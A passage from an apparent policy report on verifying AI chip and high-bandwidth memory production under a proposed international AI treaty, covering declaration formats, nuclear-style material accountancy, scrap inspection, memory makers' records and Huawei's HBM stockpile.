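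The MIRI draft requires a first register of AI chip clusters within 120 days and an update at least every 90 days. That is too slow for memory, because packaging takes about eight weeks and a stack could arrive just after one declaration and leave in a finished accelerator before the next. Monthly declarations would avoid this. The draft also requires 14 days' notice and approval for each transfer of AI chips. Applying that rule to memory would be a lot of work, since hundreds of thousands of stacks ship every month. Memory makers could instead file a delivery schedule two weeks ahead and report any changes.

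The first declaration should also cover existing stocks at memory makers, packaging plants, chip designers and distributors, including failed stacks.

A memory maker's monthly declaration might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Field | Sample entry | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|
| Site and period | Plant A, March 1–31 | Ties the figures to a place that inspectors can visit |
| Product | 12 DRAM dies, 36 GB, 2.4 TB/s | Shows which definition applies |
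| DRAM dies put into stacks | 1,320,000 | Sets a ceiling on output |
| Base dies used, and their supplier | 110,000, outside foundry | Gives a second count from another firm |
| Stacks that passed / failed testing | 99,000 / 11,000 | Accounts for every stack started |
| Good stacks in stock on March 1 | 20,000 | Must match February's closing figure |
| Good stacks shipped | 97,000 | Buyers' receipts should match |
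| Good stacks used up in testing | 500 | Explains losses after production |
| Good stacks in stock on March 31 | 21,500 | Inspectors can count these |
| Each shipment | Date, lot numbers, packaging site, chip designer | Lets inspectors follow individual lots |
| Failed stacks | 11,000 in sealed storage | Prevents salvage |
| Unstacked dies with TSVs | 400,000 in stock, none shipped | Covers stacking at another site |

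The product field is necessary because stacks vary in capacity. An HBM4 die holds 24 or 32 gigabits, according to All About Circuits, so a stack can hold anywhere from 12 to 64 gigabytes, depending on how many dies it contains. The field for failed stacks follows the MIRI draft, which prohibits unauthorized salvage of AI chips and counts broken chips as working until someone certifies their destruction.

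A packaging house would declare both memory and logic. This sample is for an accelerator with two logic dies and eight stacks.

| Field | Sample entry | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|
| Site, period and process | Plant B, March 1–31, silicon interposer | Identifies the line |
| HBM stacks: opening stock, received, used, closing stock | 30,000; 80,000; 76,000; 34,000 | The memory makers' records should match the receipts |
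| Logic dies: opening stock, received, used, closing stock | 25,000; 20,000; 19,000; 26,000 | Reveals a growing stockpile |
| Logic die maker, designer and die size | Foundry C, designer D, 800 mm² | Identifies large orders without visiting the fab |
| Packages: in process on March 1, started, passed, failed, in process on March 31 | 18,000; 9,500; 9,200; 300; 18,000 | Covers unfinished accelerators |
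| Failed packages | 300, holding 2,400 stacks, in sealed storage | Explains lost memory |
| Accelerators shipped | 9,000, with serial numbers and destinations | Links to the chip registry |
| Accelerators in stock on March 31 | 700, up from 500 | Inspectors can count these |
| Work done by other firms | Final test at Plant E | Adds a site to visit |

The entries for logic dies would provide the kind of record that was missing in Huawei's case.

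### Trade secrets and managed access

Memory makers would object to disclosing much of this. They have less to protect in the finished product, because anyone can buy an accelerator and cut it open. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, an analysis of Micron's HBM3E, covers the density of the TSVs, the bonding materials and the spacing of the connections. But such an analysis can't reveal yields, machine settings or who has ordered what. The sample declaration does reveal the yield, since 99,000 good stacks out of 110,000 is 90 percent. If it omitted the failures, inspectors couldn't tell scrapped stacks from diverted ones.

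The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure called managed access for inspections of sensitive sites. The host may cover equipment, put away papers and log off computers, or let inspectors choose a random selection of rooms instead of seeing them all. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns another way. The Additional Protocol of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) allows similar arrangements to protect commercial information, provided the agency can still do its job. At an HBM plant, inspectors could count wafers and stacks at the entrance to the stacking hall, while the maker covered the control screens on the bonding machines.

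Monitoring the exits is less intrusive still. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stayed outside former missile plants, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. This worked because missiles are big, but a person could carry dozens of HBM stacks in a coat pocket, so inspectors would need access to the shipping dock and the storerooms, probably with seals and cameras. Scher and colleagues report that the IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in use.

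The remaining problem is that inspectors could take home commercial secrets. A Chinese inspector at SK Hynix, for example, would be visiting the leading competitor of China's own memory industry. Under the MIRI draft's rules for reviewing AI training data, inspectors read the data on site, the host logs their access, and no storage device leaves the building. A memory maker could keep its lot records under the same conditions and send only monthly totals to the inspectorate, which would not pass on individual companies' yields to other governments. These rules would slow an investigation, but without them South Korea would have little reason to agree.

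### When the numbers don't match

The US export rule already has a procedure for missing HBM. It applies to memory below the 3.3 limit that a seller ships without a license, and the *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* notice introduced a code for such exports. The seller must ship the memory directly to the packaging site, not through a distributor. Unless the site belongs to a company from the US or an allied country, it must send the finished packages back, and the seller checks that they contain as many HBM units as it shipped. If the gap exceeds 1 percent, the seller must stop dealing with that site and the chip's designer until it can explain the gap. If it can't, then within 60 days of discovering the gap it must report the quantities, the companies involved, the end use and the steps it has taken in response. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about ten reports a year.

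A treaty could use the same procedure but would need different numbers. A compliant plant's normal packaging losses would often exceed 1 percent, so the count would have to include failed packages. But 1 percent is a lot for a large plant. One percent of the 576,000 stacks that go into Rubin each month is enough for 720 GPUs, or ten full racks. The 60-day deadline is also too long, because a packaging plant could turn the missing stacks into finished accelerators in that time.

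A faster procedure might give the plant one week to explain the gap, while keeping the affected lots on site under seal. Inspectors would recount in the second week. If the gap remained, memory makers would suspend deliveries to the plant and the inspectorate would inform every party. The limit on gaps should be both a number of stacks and a percentage, and it should also apply to the running total, since small monthly gaps add up.

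Inspectors may need to search a site that nobody declared. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council approves these challenge inspections and must reach consensus on proactive decisions. If approving an inspection counts as a proactive decision, the United States or China could block a search of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much better rule for this purpose, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it.

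### If a producing state stays out

The United States and China could not set up this system alone, since SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean and TSMC is Taiwanese. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

If South Korea refused to join, the United States would still have some leverage. Its export rule applies to SK Hynix and Samsung because, as CSIS explains, both use American machines to make their chips. Washington could demand shipment records on that basis, but China would have to trust figures collected by its main rival. Packaging plants inside the agreement could also declare the Korean memory they receive, but neither China nor the inspectorate would have a reliable count of the stacks that went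 elsewhere.

China's absence would be harder to make up for, because it has its own memory makers, packaging plants and logic fabs. CSIS notes that Washington doesn't expect Chinese firms inside China to comply with its export rules. The MIRI draft would deny holdouts AI chips and the machines for making them, while letting members keep using theirs under supervision. This would slow the growth of China's production and give it a reason to join. But until it joined, China wouldn't declare its existing production lines, and the other parties would have to estimate the output of those lines from outside.

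## Reconciling memory, packaging and accelerator counts

In material accountancy, a method from nuclear inspections, inspectors compare what a plant says it received, used, lost and shipped with what is still in its storerooms, and investigate whatever is missing. For AI chip production, they would calculate how many accelerators should have been made from the declared packaging wafers and memory stacks. If the plants declared fewer, the rest may be outside the agreement.

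In Plant B's hypothetical March declaration, the plant used 76,000 HBM stacks and 19,000 logic dies. At eight stacks and two dies per accelerator, both figures imply that it started 9,500 packages, which is the number it declared. Work in progress stayed level at 18,000 packages, so 9,500 must also have come off the line, which matches the 9,200 declared as passing and the 300 declared as failing. But the figures would also balance if only 200 had failed and the plant had kept 100 working accelerators and declared them as failures.

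### From wafers to accelerators

Epoch AI starts with finished accelerators and calculates the inputs they needed:

packaging wafers = accelerators ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Its memory formula is in dollars. The equivalent in stacks is:

HBM stacks = accelerators × stacks per accelerator ÷ packaging yield

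Packaging yield appears in all three because a failed package takes its dies and memory with it. For an accelerator with two logic dies, "dies per wafer" means pairs of dies. An inspector would run the first formula backward:

accelerators = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

The wafers are easy to count, and the number of packages per wafer is fixed and visible on the wafer. The yield, however, comes from the plant's own report of how many packages passed its tests, so it is the obvious number to falsify.

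Epoch AI estimates the world's 2025 supply of CoWoS packaging at 580,000 to 625,000 wafers, after adjusting for the delay between packaging and sale. If the supply were 600,000 wafers with 15 packages on each, plants that reported a yield of 94 percent when it was really 95 would hide 90,000 accelerators.

Fifteen packages per wafer is about right for Nvidia's Blackwell. The Nvidia film described earlier shows a wafer with room for 16. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts packaging at $1,100 for each B200, a Blackwell model, and Epoch AI assumes $17,000 for a packaging wafer of that type, which implies about 15.5 good packages per wafer. Both prices are rough, so the close agreement is partly luck. Dividing the wafer's area by the area of the dies and memory stacks gives a count that is much too high, because the interposer needs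 extra space and rectangles don't fill a round wafer. Two 800-square-millimeter dies and eight stacks of 11 by 11 millimeters cover about 2,570 square millimeters, and a 12-inch wafer has about 27 times that area.

Other accelerators are much smaller than a Blackwell. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs used 51,000 packaging wafers in 2024. Its table of quarterly chip sales, shifted by the packaging delay, implies about 2.25 million TPUs from those wafers, or 44 per wafer. At that rate, an error of one percentage point in yield on 600,000 wafers would hide 264,000 accelerators, though each would be far less powerful than a Blackwell.

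The number of missing chips is therefore a poor measure of the missing computing power. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by that of Nvidia's H100. A Blackwell counts as about 2.5 and the average TPU of 2024 as about 0.4. At 16 packages per wafer, an error of one percentage point in yield would hide 96,000 Blackwells, or about 243,000 H100-equivalents, while the 264,000 TPUs amount to only about 110,000 H100-equivalents.

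### One year worked through

The table assumes that every packaging wafer in 2025 carried Blackwells, but Nvidia used about 377,000 wafers that year, some of them for older chips, while Google used 81,000 and AMD 55,000. The 95 percent packaging yield is the top of Epoch AI's range for the B200, and the 60 percent die yield is Epoch AI's central value. About 60 dies of this size fit on a logic wafer.

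| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Packages started | 600,000 wafers × 16 | 9,600,000 |
| Good accelerators | 95% of packages started | 9,120,000 |
| Failed packages | 5% of packages started | 480,000 |
| HBM stacks used | 8 per package | 76,800,000 |
| Stacks lost in failed packages | 8 per failed package | 3,840,000 |
| Logic dies used | 2 per package | 19,200,000 |
| Logic wafers | 19,200,000 ÷ (60 × 60%) | about 533,000 |

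Outsiders don't know these yields, so for the B200 Epoch AI used a range of 65 to 95 percent for packaging yield and 40 to 70 percent for die yield. It gave each uncertain quantity a triangular distribution, which needs only a lowest, a highest and a most likely value. It then ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing one value for each quantity in each run, and reported the median and the range that contains the middle 90 percent of results.

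With 9.6 million packages, the 30-point range in packaging yield alone creates an uncertainty of 2.9 million accelerators. Actual yields are probably now near the top of that range. Epoch AI found that they improved during 2025, and TrendForce reported in 2026 that yields for a larger version of CoWoS had passed 99 percent. High yields help inspectors because a plant that reports scrapping 5 percent of its packages then has to explain why its yield is so much lower than other plants'.

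Epoch AI draws each value independently, so an overestimate of one quantity often offsets an underestimate of another. That is reasonable when the errors are unintentional, but a cheating plant would choose errors that all skew in the same direction, so they would not offset each other. This limits how far an inspectorate can rely on the method.

### Delays and stocks

Packaging takes about eight weeks, so Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of the memory and packaging in a quarter's accelerators to the previous quarter and one-third to the quarter of shipment. Without an adjustment like this, ordinary growth looks like cheating. Suppose that plants ship 1 million accelerators in one quarter and 1.2 million in the next. During the first quarter, they start about 1.13 million packages (a third of the first figure plus two-thirds of the second). An inspector who compared packages started with accelerators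 shipped that quarter would find about 12 percent of the packages missing, though they were still in production.

Inspectors inside the plants wouldn't need the two-thirds rule. They could count the unfinished packages at the start and end of each month:

expected good accelerators = packages in process at the start + packages started − failures − packages in process at the end

Stocks of parts are harder to account for, because several companies hold them and some hardly show in public accounts. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes TSMC's "die bank", a stock of almost finished wafers that the company keeps on its own books until a customer wants them. Nvidia was then ordering H100 wafers well before anyone had the capacity to package them. The stored wafers didn't appear in Nvidia's inventory or in TSMC's revenue, so an inspector who worked from revenue would have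 missed them and underestimated later accelerator production.

Memory also accumulates before packaging. Nvidia had $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 percent of the company's inventory to GPUs and assumes that HBM makes up 30 to 70 percent of the GPU raw materials. At the midpoints of those ranges and a price of $15 a gigabyte, the stock would include enough HBM for about 330,000 B300s. Varying only the HBM share across its range gives estimates from about 200,000 to 460,000. Someone with access to the storerooms could count the memory instead of estimating it.

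Finished chips can also be absent from sales figures for innocent reasons. When the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI divided that by its estimate of what an H20 cost to make and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matched independent reports. The match is encouraging, but the method relied on Nvidia announcing the loss. Until then, these chips had used up memory and packaging without appearing in sales figures.

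### Counting the stacks as well

A second count, of memory stacks, helps against some kinds of cheating but not others. Suppose the operators of a group of plants want to hide the 96,000 Blackwells. Those chips contain 768,000 stacks, and the operators need a false explanation of what happened to the packages.

The plants might say that faulty interposers forced them to leave 96,000 places on their wafers empty. The wafer count can't disprove this, but the stack count can. Empty places use no memory, yet the memory makers' records would show 768,000 stacks going into the plants with no declared use.

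The plants might instead say that they filled the places but the packages failed. Both counts would be consistent with this lie, since a failed package also uses eight stacks. Counting stacks confirms how many packages a plant started, but not how many worked. To check that, inspectors need to see the failed packages. If the claim were true, the plants should have an extra 96,000 of them, containing 768,000 stacks.

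Falsifying both counts together takes either a memory maker's help or a hidden stock of stacks made before the agreement. The memory maker would report a slightly lower yield and ship the extra stacks secretly, which would let the packaging plants claim empty places. At a stacking yield of 90 percent, the memory industry would have to understate its yield by 0.9 percentage points, which would be hard to spot in the totals. If SK Hynix made the memory and TSMC packaged it, companies in different countries would have to conspire. But Samsung both makes HBM and offers advanced packaging, and Patel and colleagues noted that Baidu, the Chinese internet company, had used Samsung's packaging for some accelerators. A government with its own memory makers and packaging plants could order both to lie.

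Inspectors would also need to check the number of stacks per accelerator. The standard H100 has five memory stacks and a piece of plain silicon that looks like a sixth but only supports the package. If a maker declared six stacks and used five, every five accelerators would free enough memory for one more. Inspectors could catch this by reading the memory capacity of a few finished chips, since five 16-gigabyte stacks give 80 gigabytes and six give 96. They could also take some apart, as TechInsights did with a chip from a commercial server. Its *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) reports two logic dies and eight stacks, which matches Nvidia's description.

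### How nuclear inspectors treat the gap

In nuclear safeguards, the gap is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines it as:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

For Plant B's memory in March, the MUF is (30,000 + 80,000 − 76,000) − 34,000, or zero. If inspectors counted only 33,400 stacks in the storeroom at the end of the month, the MUF would be 600 stacks, enough for 75 accelerators.

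The IAEA treats a gap differently depending on the form of the material. Fuel assemblies are separate, identifiable items, so the gap should be exactly zero, and anything else needs investigating. Powders, liquids and gases are bulk material, which nobody can weigh or sample perfectly. Some of it also sticks to the inside of pipes and filters, so inspectors expect a gap even at a plant that has diverted nothing. They combine the measurement errors in all four terms of the equation into an overall uncertainty for the MUF and judge the gap against it.

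The expected measurement uncertainty (one standard deviation) is 0.2 percent of the material for uranium enrichment, 1 percent for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, 4 percent for scrap in separate storage and 25 percent for waste. The IAEA calls the amount of missing material that would matter a significant quantity. This is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. A plant that extracts 800 kilograms of plutonium a year therefore has an uncertainty of 8 kilograms, or one significant quantity, and at a larger plant the measurements alone could not rule out a loss of that size.

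HBM stacks and finished packages are much more like nuclear fuel assemblies than like nuclear powder, because they can be counted one by one and no material is lost to evaporation or residue in pipes. Inspectors should therefore expect no gap between recorded and actual counts, and accept no allowance for measurement error. The 1 percent tolerance in the US export rule for HBM would be strange by this standard, except as a threshold for punishment. Packaging is harder to verify than fuel storage because the plant sorts its output into good and bad units, and inspectors have to decide whether to believe the results.

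The IAEA's list of ways to conceal a diversion includes this trick, as overstated discards. A plant could also remove small amounts over a long period, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. Nuclear inspectors guard against this by adding up the gaps from successive periods, and inspectors counting accelerators would need to do the same. Twelve monthly losses of 330 Blackwells would add up to a cluster of almost 4,000, though each loss is only 0.04 percent of an average month's production in the worked example.

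How often inspectors check a material depends partly on how quickly someone could use it if it went missing. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into weapon parts takes 7 to 10 days, while low-enriched uranium takes 3 to 12 months. The same logic suggests checking finished accelerators most often, because they are ready to use. Memory stacks still need about eight weeks in a packaging plant, so inspectors could check them less often.

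### How large a gap would matter

Nobody has agreed on a significant quantity for accelerators, but treaty proposals give some idea of the range. MIRI's draft would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s. Two of the other proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* set absolute limits on computing speed, at 10<sup>19</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a party might succeed in hiding a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

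| Quantity to detect | Blackwells | HBM stacks | Share of the year's packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 16 H100-equivalents | 7 | 56 | less than 0.0001% |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | about 4,000 | about 32,000 | 0.04% |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | about 40,000 | about 320,000 | 0.4% |
| One point of packaging yield | 96,000 | 768,000 | 1% |

Misstating yield by one percentage point could therefore hide enough chips for two of the largest clusters in that range, or about 24 of the smallest. To rule out even one cluster of 100,000, inspectors would have to know the world's packaging yield to within 0.4 points. For a cluster of 10,000, they would need to know it to within 0.04 points. Yield estimates are unlikely to be that accurate, so inspectors would have to count failed packages one by one. Accounting would not work at the 16-H100 level, because an innocent clerical error could lose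 track of 56 stacks.

### What outsiders can already trace

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. These figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI says that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the world's total. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to owners in China and 3.4 million to "other" owners. Epoch AI knows some of these other owners, including smaller companies such as Tesla, but has no full breakdown. Most of the chips in this group are made by Nvidia.

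Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million with no known owner. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The figure is useful for chips already sold, but identifying a chip's owner does not establish where the chip is. Epoch AI has identified the data centers for only 15 percent of the total.

More importantly for production monitoring, Epoch AI estimates the 20.2 million largely from sales revenue, so the total would omit any accelerator that a plant made secretly and never sold. The uncertainty ranges are also too wide to show that one is missing. For the B300 in the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's central estimate is 541,000, with a 90 percent range from 461,000 to 638,000. The width of that range is about 450,000 H100-equivalents.

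Outsiders can also test the estimates by comparing supply with use. If accelerators seem to have used more memory than the world made, something in the estimates must be wrong. For 2025, Epoch AI finds about a 5 percent chance of this for HBM and almost none for packaging, so both probably had a real remainder. Quarterly figures are less reliable. For HBM in the last quarter of 2024, when Chinese companies were stockpiling, two pages of Epoch AI's documentation give remainders of 36 and 38 percent. The market was worth $7.5 billion that quarter, so the difference would buy the memory for about 35,000 B300s.

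Outside forecasters disagree by more than this. For Google's TPUs in 2025, JP Morgan estimates 96,000 packaging wafers and Epoch AI estimates 81,000, a difference of 660,000 accelerators at 44 TPUs per wafer. JP Morgan's figure may be higher because it includes other companies' chips. For Nvidia's packaging wafers in 2024, JP Morgan's estimate is within 3 percent of Epoch AI's.

Plant records would give much better figures than these public estimates because they would replace nearly every assumption with a count. For example, Epoch AI has to guess how much of Nvidia's unfinished inventory has reached packaging, which the plant could look up. Epoch AI first assumed half and now assumes 70 percent, with a range of 55 to 82 percent.

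Records from declared plants would not cover an undeclared plant. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that an older nuclear inspection system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. The weapons programs involved all ended or were discovered before producing a weapon, mostly because of intelligence tips rather than accountancy. For accelerators, the memory count gives some protection because a secret packaging plant would also need memory stacks. If the memory makers are part of the agreement and report honestly, those stacks will appear in their records as shipments that no declared plant received.

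### Checking the scrap

If inspectors watch the plant destroy each failed package, they don't need to find out whether it works, because it can't end up in a secret cluster. The number of good accelerators is then the number of packages that came off the line minus the number destroyed, so the calculation doesn't need the claimed yield. In the worked example, 480,000 failures a year is about 1,300 a day across all plants, which a few sites with shredders could handle. Destroying failed packages promptly also stops a plant from showing inspectors the same scrap twice.

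This moves the problem to whether the scrap is genuine. To hide 96,000 accelerators, the plants would have to hand over 96,000 fakes among their 480,000 real failures, so one package in six would be fake. Inspectors can find this by sampling at random. If a fraction *f* of the packages are fake, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If one in six packages is fake, a sample of 25 gives inspectors a 99 percent chance of finding at least one fake. If the plants wanted to hide only 4,000 accelerators, about one package in 120 would be fake, and inspectors would need to sample about 360 for a 95 percent chance. That is still a small number for a year of inspections worldwide, but the odds hold only if the inspectors choose the packages and can recognize a fake.

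Weighing is the cheapest test. A stack measuring 11 by 11 millimeters and 775 micrometers tall weighs about a fifth of a gram if it is nearly all silicon, so the 768,000 stacks in the hidden accelerators weigh about 170 kilograms. Inspectors could weigh scrap packages to detect missing memory without learning anything about the packages' design. But a block of plain silicon weighs about the same as a stack, and the industry already knows how to mount one, as the H100's dummy shows. Inspectors would need to X-ray the sampled packages or cut them open to see the layers of memory.

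Serial numbers make failed packages harder to fake. The plant would number each package when assembly starts, and record its place on the wafer and the lots that its dies and stacks came from. A failed package should then match an entry that inspectors received weeks earlier, before anyone knew it would fail. The memory maker's shipping records should list the same stack lots. The IAEA similarly matches each shipment of nuclear material with its receipt, but it reports the results to governments only twice a year, which would be too slow for accelerators.

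The most convincing fake packages would be made from real rejected parts. At a die yield of 60 percent, the example year produces nearly 13 million bad logic dies, and the memory makers would have millions of bad stacks. A package made from these would pass weighing and X-ray inspection, and would fail its electrical test just as a real failed package does. Inspectors should therefore have the rejected dies and stacks destroyed as well. A plant that kept some back would still need somewhere to assemble them. Making 96,000 fake packages would take another 6,000 packaging wafers, which the plant would have to keep out of the wafer count.

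A plant could cheat most easily on new products. Blackwell's version of CoWoS had poor yields until a change to one of the manufacturing masks fixed the problem in late 2024. Even an honest plant in that position has a lot of scrap and no settled yield to compare it with, so inspectors should take larger samples during the first few months of any new design.

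## Checking memory makers' shipment and customer records

Counting memory stacks inside packaging plants is only useful if inspectors know how many stacks the memory makers sent there. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron already record most of this information because they need to trace faults, bill customers and plan production. Inspectors would need access to those records and a way to check their accuracy.

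### What the makers already record

A memory maker gives each batch of wafers a lot number and records which lots went into which stacks. If a customer reports faulty memory, the maker can trace the fault to a wafer or a machine. Inspectors could use the same numbers to trace a stack found in an undeclared accelerator to its first buyer. Someone could erase a printed number, so an electronic identity inside the stack would be more reliable.

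Before large deliveries begin, the maker and the customer test the memory with the customer's processor until the customer approves it. This process, called qualification, gives the maker its best information about what the stacks are for. A supply contract then sets volumes well ahead of delivery.

| Record | What inspectors need | What the maker can keep private | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
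| Lot and stack numbers | The numbers in each shipment | Machine settings and process history | Stacks from accelerators that inspectors take apart |
| Qualification | The customer, the processor and the approved stack | Test results | Sales of the finished product |
| Supply contracts | Volumes and delivery dates | Prices | Actual deliveries |
| Deliveries | Date, quantity, buyer and packaging site | Freight costs | The packaging plant's receipts and customs filings |
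| Returns | Quantity, lot numbers and what became of the stacks | Cause of the failure | The customer's own shipping records |

The US procedure for shipping older memory without a license already creates some of these records. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the designer of the finished chip to buy the memory directly, and the memory must be shipped directly to the packaging site. The site must also send the memory's producer a written confirmation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. These steps involve three companies, so hiding a diversion would require false records at more than one of them.

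### Testing the records

Inspectors who sample from a memory maker's list of shipments can only check the shipments on that list. To find missing ones, they have to start from another record, such as a payment in the maker's bank account or a delivery in a packaging plant's log, and look for the matching shipment on the list.

Inspectors can also check shipment records against customers' stocks. For each customer, deliveries minus stacks used and returned should equal the change in stock. Nvidia's published accounts report its raw materials, but Epoch AI found the balance sheets of Google and Amazon uninformative because outside partners manufacture their chips. Inspectors would therefore need stock declarations from the companies that hold the stacks.

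Customs records are useful because exporters file them with a government for a purpose other than verification, but published trade statistics are too coarse. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May '26 Edition* (2026) reports that the value of world memory exports reached a record in April 2026, while volumes were about the same as a year earlier. Anyone inferring volumes from values would have mistaken a rise in prices for growth in shipments. The international tariff code for memory chips also doesn't separate HBM from ordinary DRAM. The *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* notice shows that a government can give HBM its own code, but that code covers only shipments under one US exception. Inspectors would need the individual filings, with the number of stacks in each, including filings for processors, because exporters can declare a package containing both memory and a processor as a processor.

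Audited accounts have a similar weakness. An auditor checks a company's total revenue, but memory makers don't consistently report HBM as a separate item. A maker could sell HBM in secret, record the money as ordinary DRAM revenue and still publish an accurate total. Inspectors would have to see the invoices behind the total, or have the auditor certify the number of HBM stacks sold.

### Estimating HBM sales from public accounts

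Outsiders can still get a rough figure for the whole market by dividing one maker's HBM revenue by its market share, as Epoch AI does for each quarter. The revenue comes mainly from SK Hynix and Micron, and the market shares come from the research firm Counterpoint. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates the market at $9.5 billion. Micron reported HBM revenue of nearly $2 billion for its fiscal quarter ending in late August, so a Micron share of 21 percent would give about that figure:

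$2.0 billion ÷ 0.21 = $9.5 billion

Small errors in Micron's share change the market estimate substantially. If the share were 19 percent, the market would be $10.5 billion, and if it were 23 percent, $8.7 billion. At $15 a gigabyte, the $1.8 billion difference would buy the memory for more than 400,000 of Nvidia's B300 accelerators. If "nearly $2 billion" meant $1.9 billion, the estimate would fall by another $0.5 billion. Micron's fiscal quarter also starts and ends about a month before the calendar quarter, which adds an error of roughly the same size at the market's rate of growth.

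SK Hynix's figures are less direct. The company said that HBM was roughly 30 percent of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40 percent in the fourth. If "roughly 30 percent" could mean 28 to 32 percent, an estimate of HBM revenue based on it could be off by about 7 percent either way, not counting any error in the market share.

Epoch AI trusts its annual totals more than its quarterly figures. Its quarterly figures for the high-bandwidth memory market add up to $18.4 billion for 2024 and $35.1 billion for 2025. Micron put the market at about $18 billion and $35 billion for those years, and Goldman Sachs put it at $36 billion for 2025. But Epoch AI used the annual figures to check its quarterly ones, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. The totals are also in dollars, which don't convert directly into quantities of memory because prices differ between generations.

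The method has a more basic flaw as a way to detect secret sales. When Epoch AI works from SK Hynix's or Micron's revenue, Samsung's sales affect the result only through Counterpoint's market shares, so the estimate would leave out a large quantity of memory that Samsung sold without Counterpoint's knowledge. Samsung was the main source of the largest known stockpile of HBM.

### The stockpile of 13 million stacks

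BIS announced its first controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and gave companies until December 31 to comply fully. According to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), Huawei had stockpiled the 13 million stacks by then.

Later accounts give the same total but differ on who supplied it. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Samsung had directly supplied 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in the month before the deadline, and that other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. AI Frontiers attributes all 13 million to Samsung, with 6 million before the announcement and 7 million after it. The September version fits the physical evidence better. According to Bloomberg Government, TechInsights took apart 910Cs and found memory from both SK Hynix and Samsung.

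The accounts also differ on the buyers. AI Frontiers names Baidu alongside Huawei, while Patel and colleagues describe Chinese customers passing the memory on to Huawei. The accounts may not be independent, since the 13 million figure first appeared in SemiAnalysis's work. There are no public shipping documents or figures from Samsung that would resolve these differences.

Samsung could have supplied seven million stacks in a month, though the number seems high. AI Frontiers values them at more than $1 billion, or at least $140 each. One billion dollars would be about an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate for the world HBM market that quarter. HBM takes more than two quarters to produce, so Samsung must have had most of the stacks in stock or nearly finished when the controls were announced. In ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, recorded on the day of the announcement,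 SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel estimated that China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM sales, and pointed out that Nvidia, Google and Amazon no longer wanted the older HBM2E. Samsung therefore had memory that few others would buy, and the US government had been signaling the controls for nine months.

The estimate that this memory was enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs is a ceiling, because it doesn't account for packaging failures. AI Frontiers assumes that 70 percent of packages work when it estimates how many accelerators China could make with its own memory. At that yield, the stockpile would be enough for about 1.1 million 910Cs. Huawei also used some of the memory in the older 910B.

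Huawei's output provides another check. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Even if each had eight stacks, they would contain only 10.5 million, leaving at least 2.5 million of the stockpile unaccounted for. Yet Patel and colleagues expected China to run short of foreign memory by the end of 2025. Packaging failures or purchases by other Chinese companies could explain the difference, or Huawei may have had more memory left than they thought. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 includes 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled memory. Those chips would need another 3.4 million stacks.

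Samsung's delivery and stock records would have settled nearly all of this. They would have shown a large stock of old memory before December, then a month of very large shipments to a few Chinese buyers, but no violation, because the sales were legal. An agreement would face the same problem of legal stockpiling, because months of negotiations give any party that expects a cap time to stock up. Inspectors should therefore ask the makers for delivery records going back at least two years before negotiations began, and ask the buyers to account for every stack they received. If a buyer refused, inspectors could subtract the memory in its known accelerators from the total delivered to it and treat the rest as a hidden stock.

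### Memory attached to weak processors

Memory kept reaching China after the controls took effect, because they don't cover memory in the same package as a processor. According to Patel and colleagues, companies in Taiwan attached Samsung's HBM2E to cheap processors weak enough to export legally, and Chinese buyers then recovered the memory.

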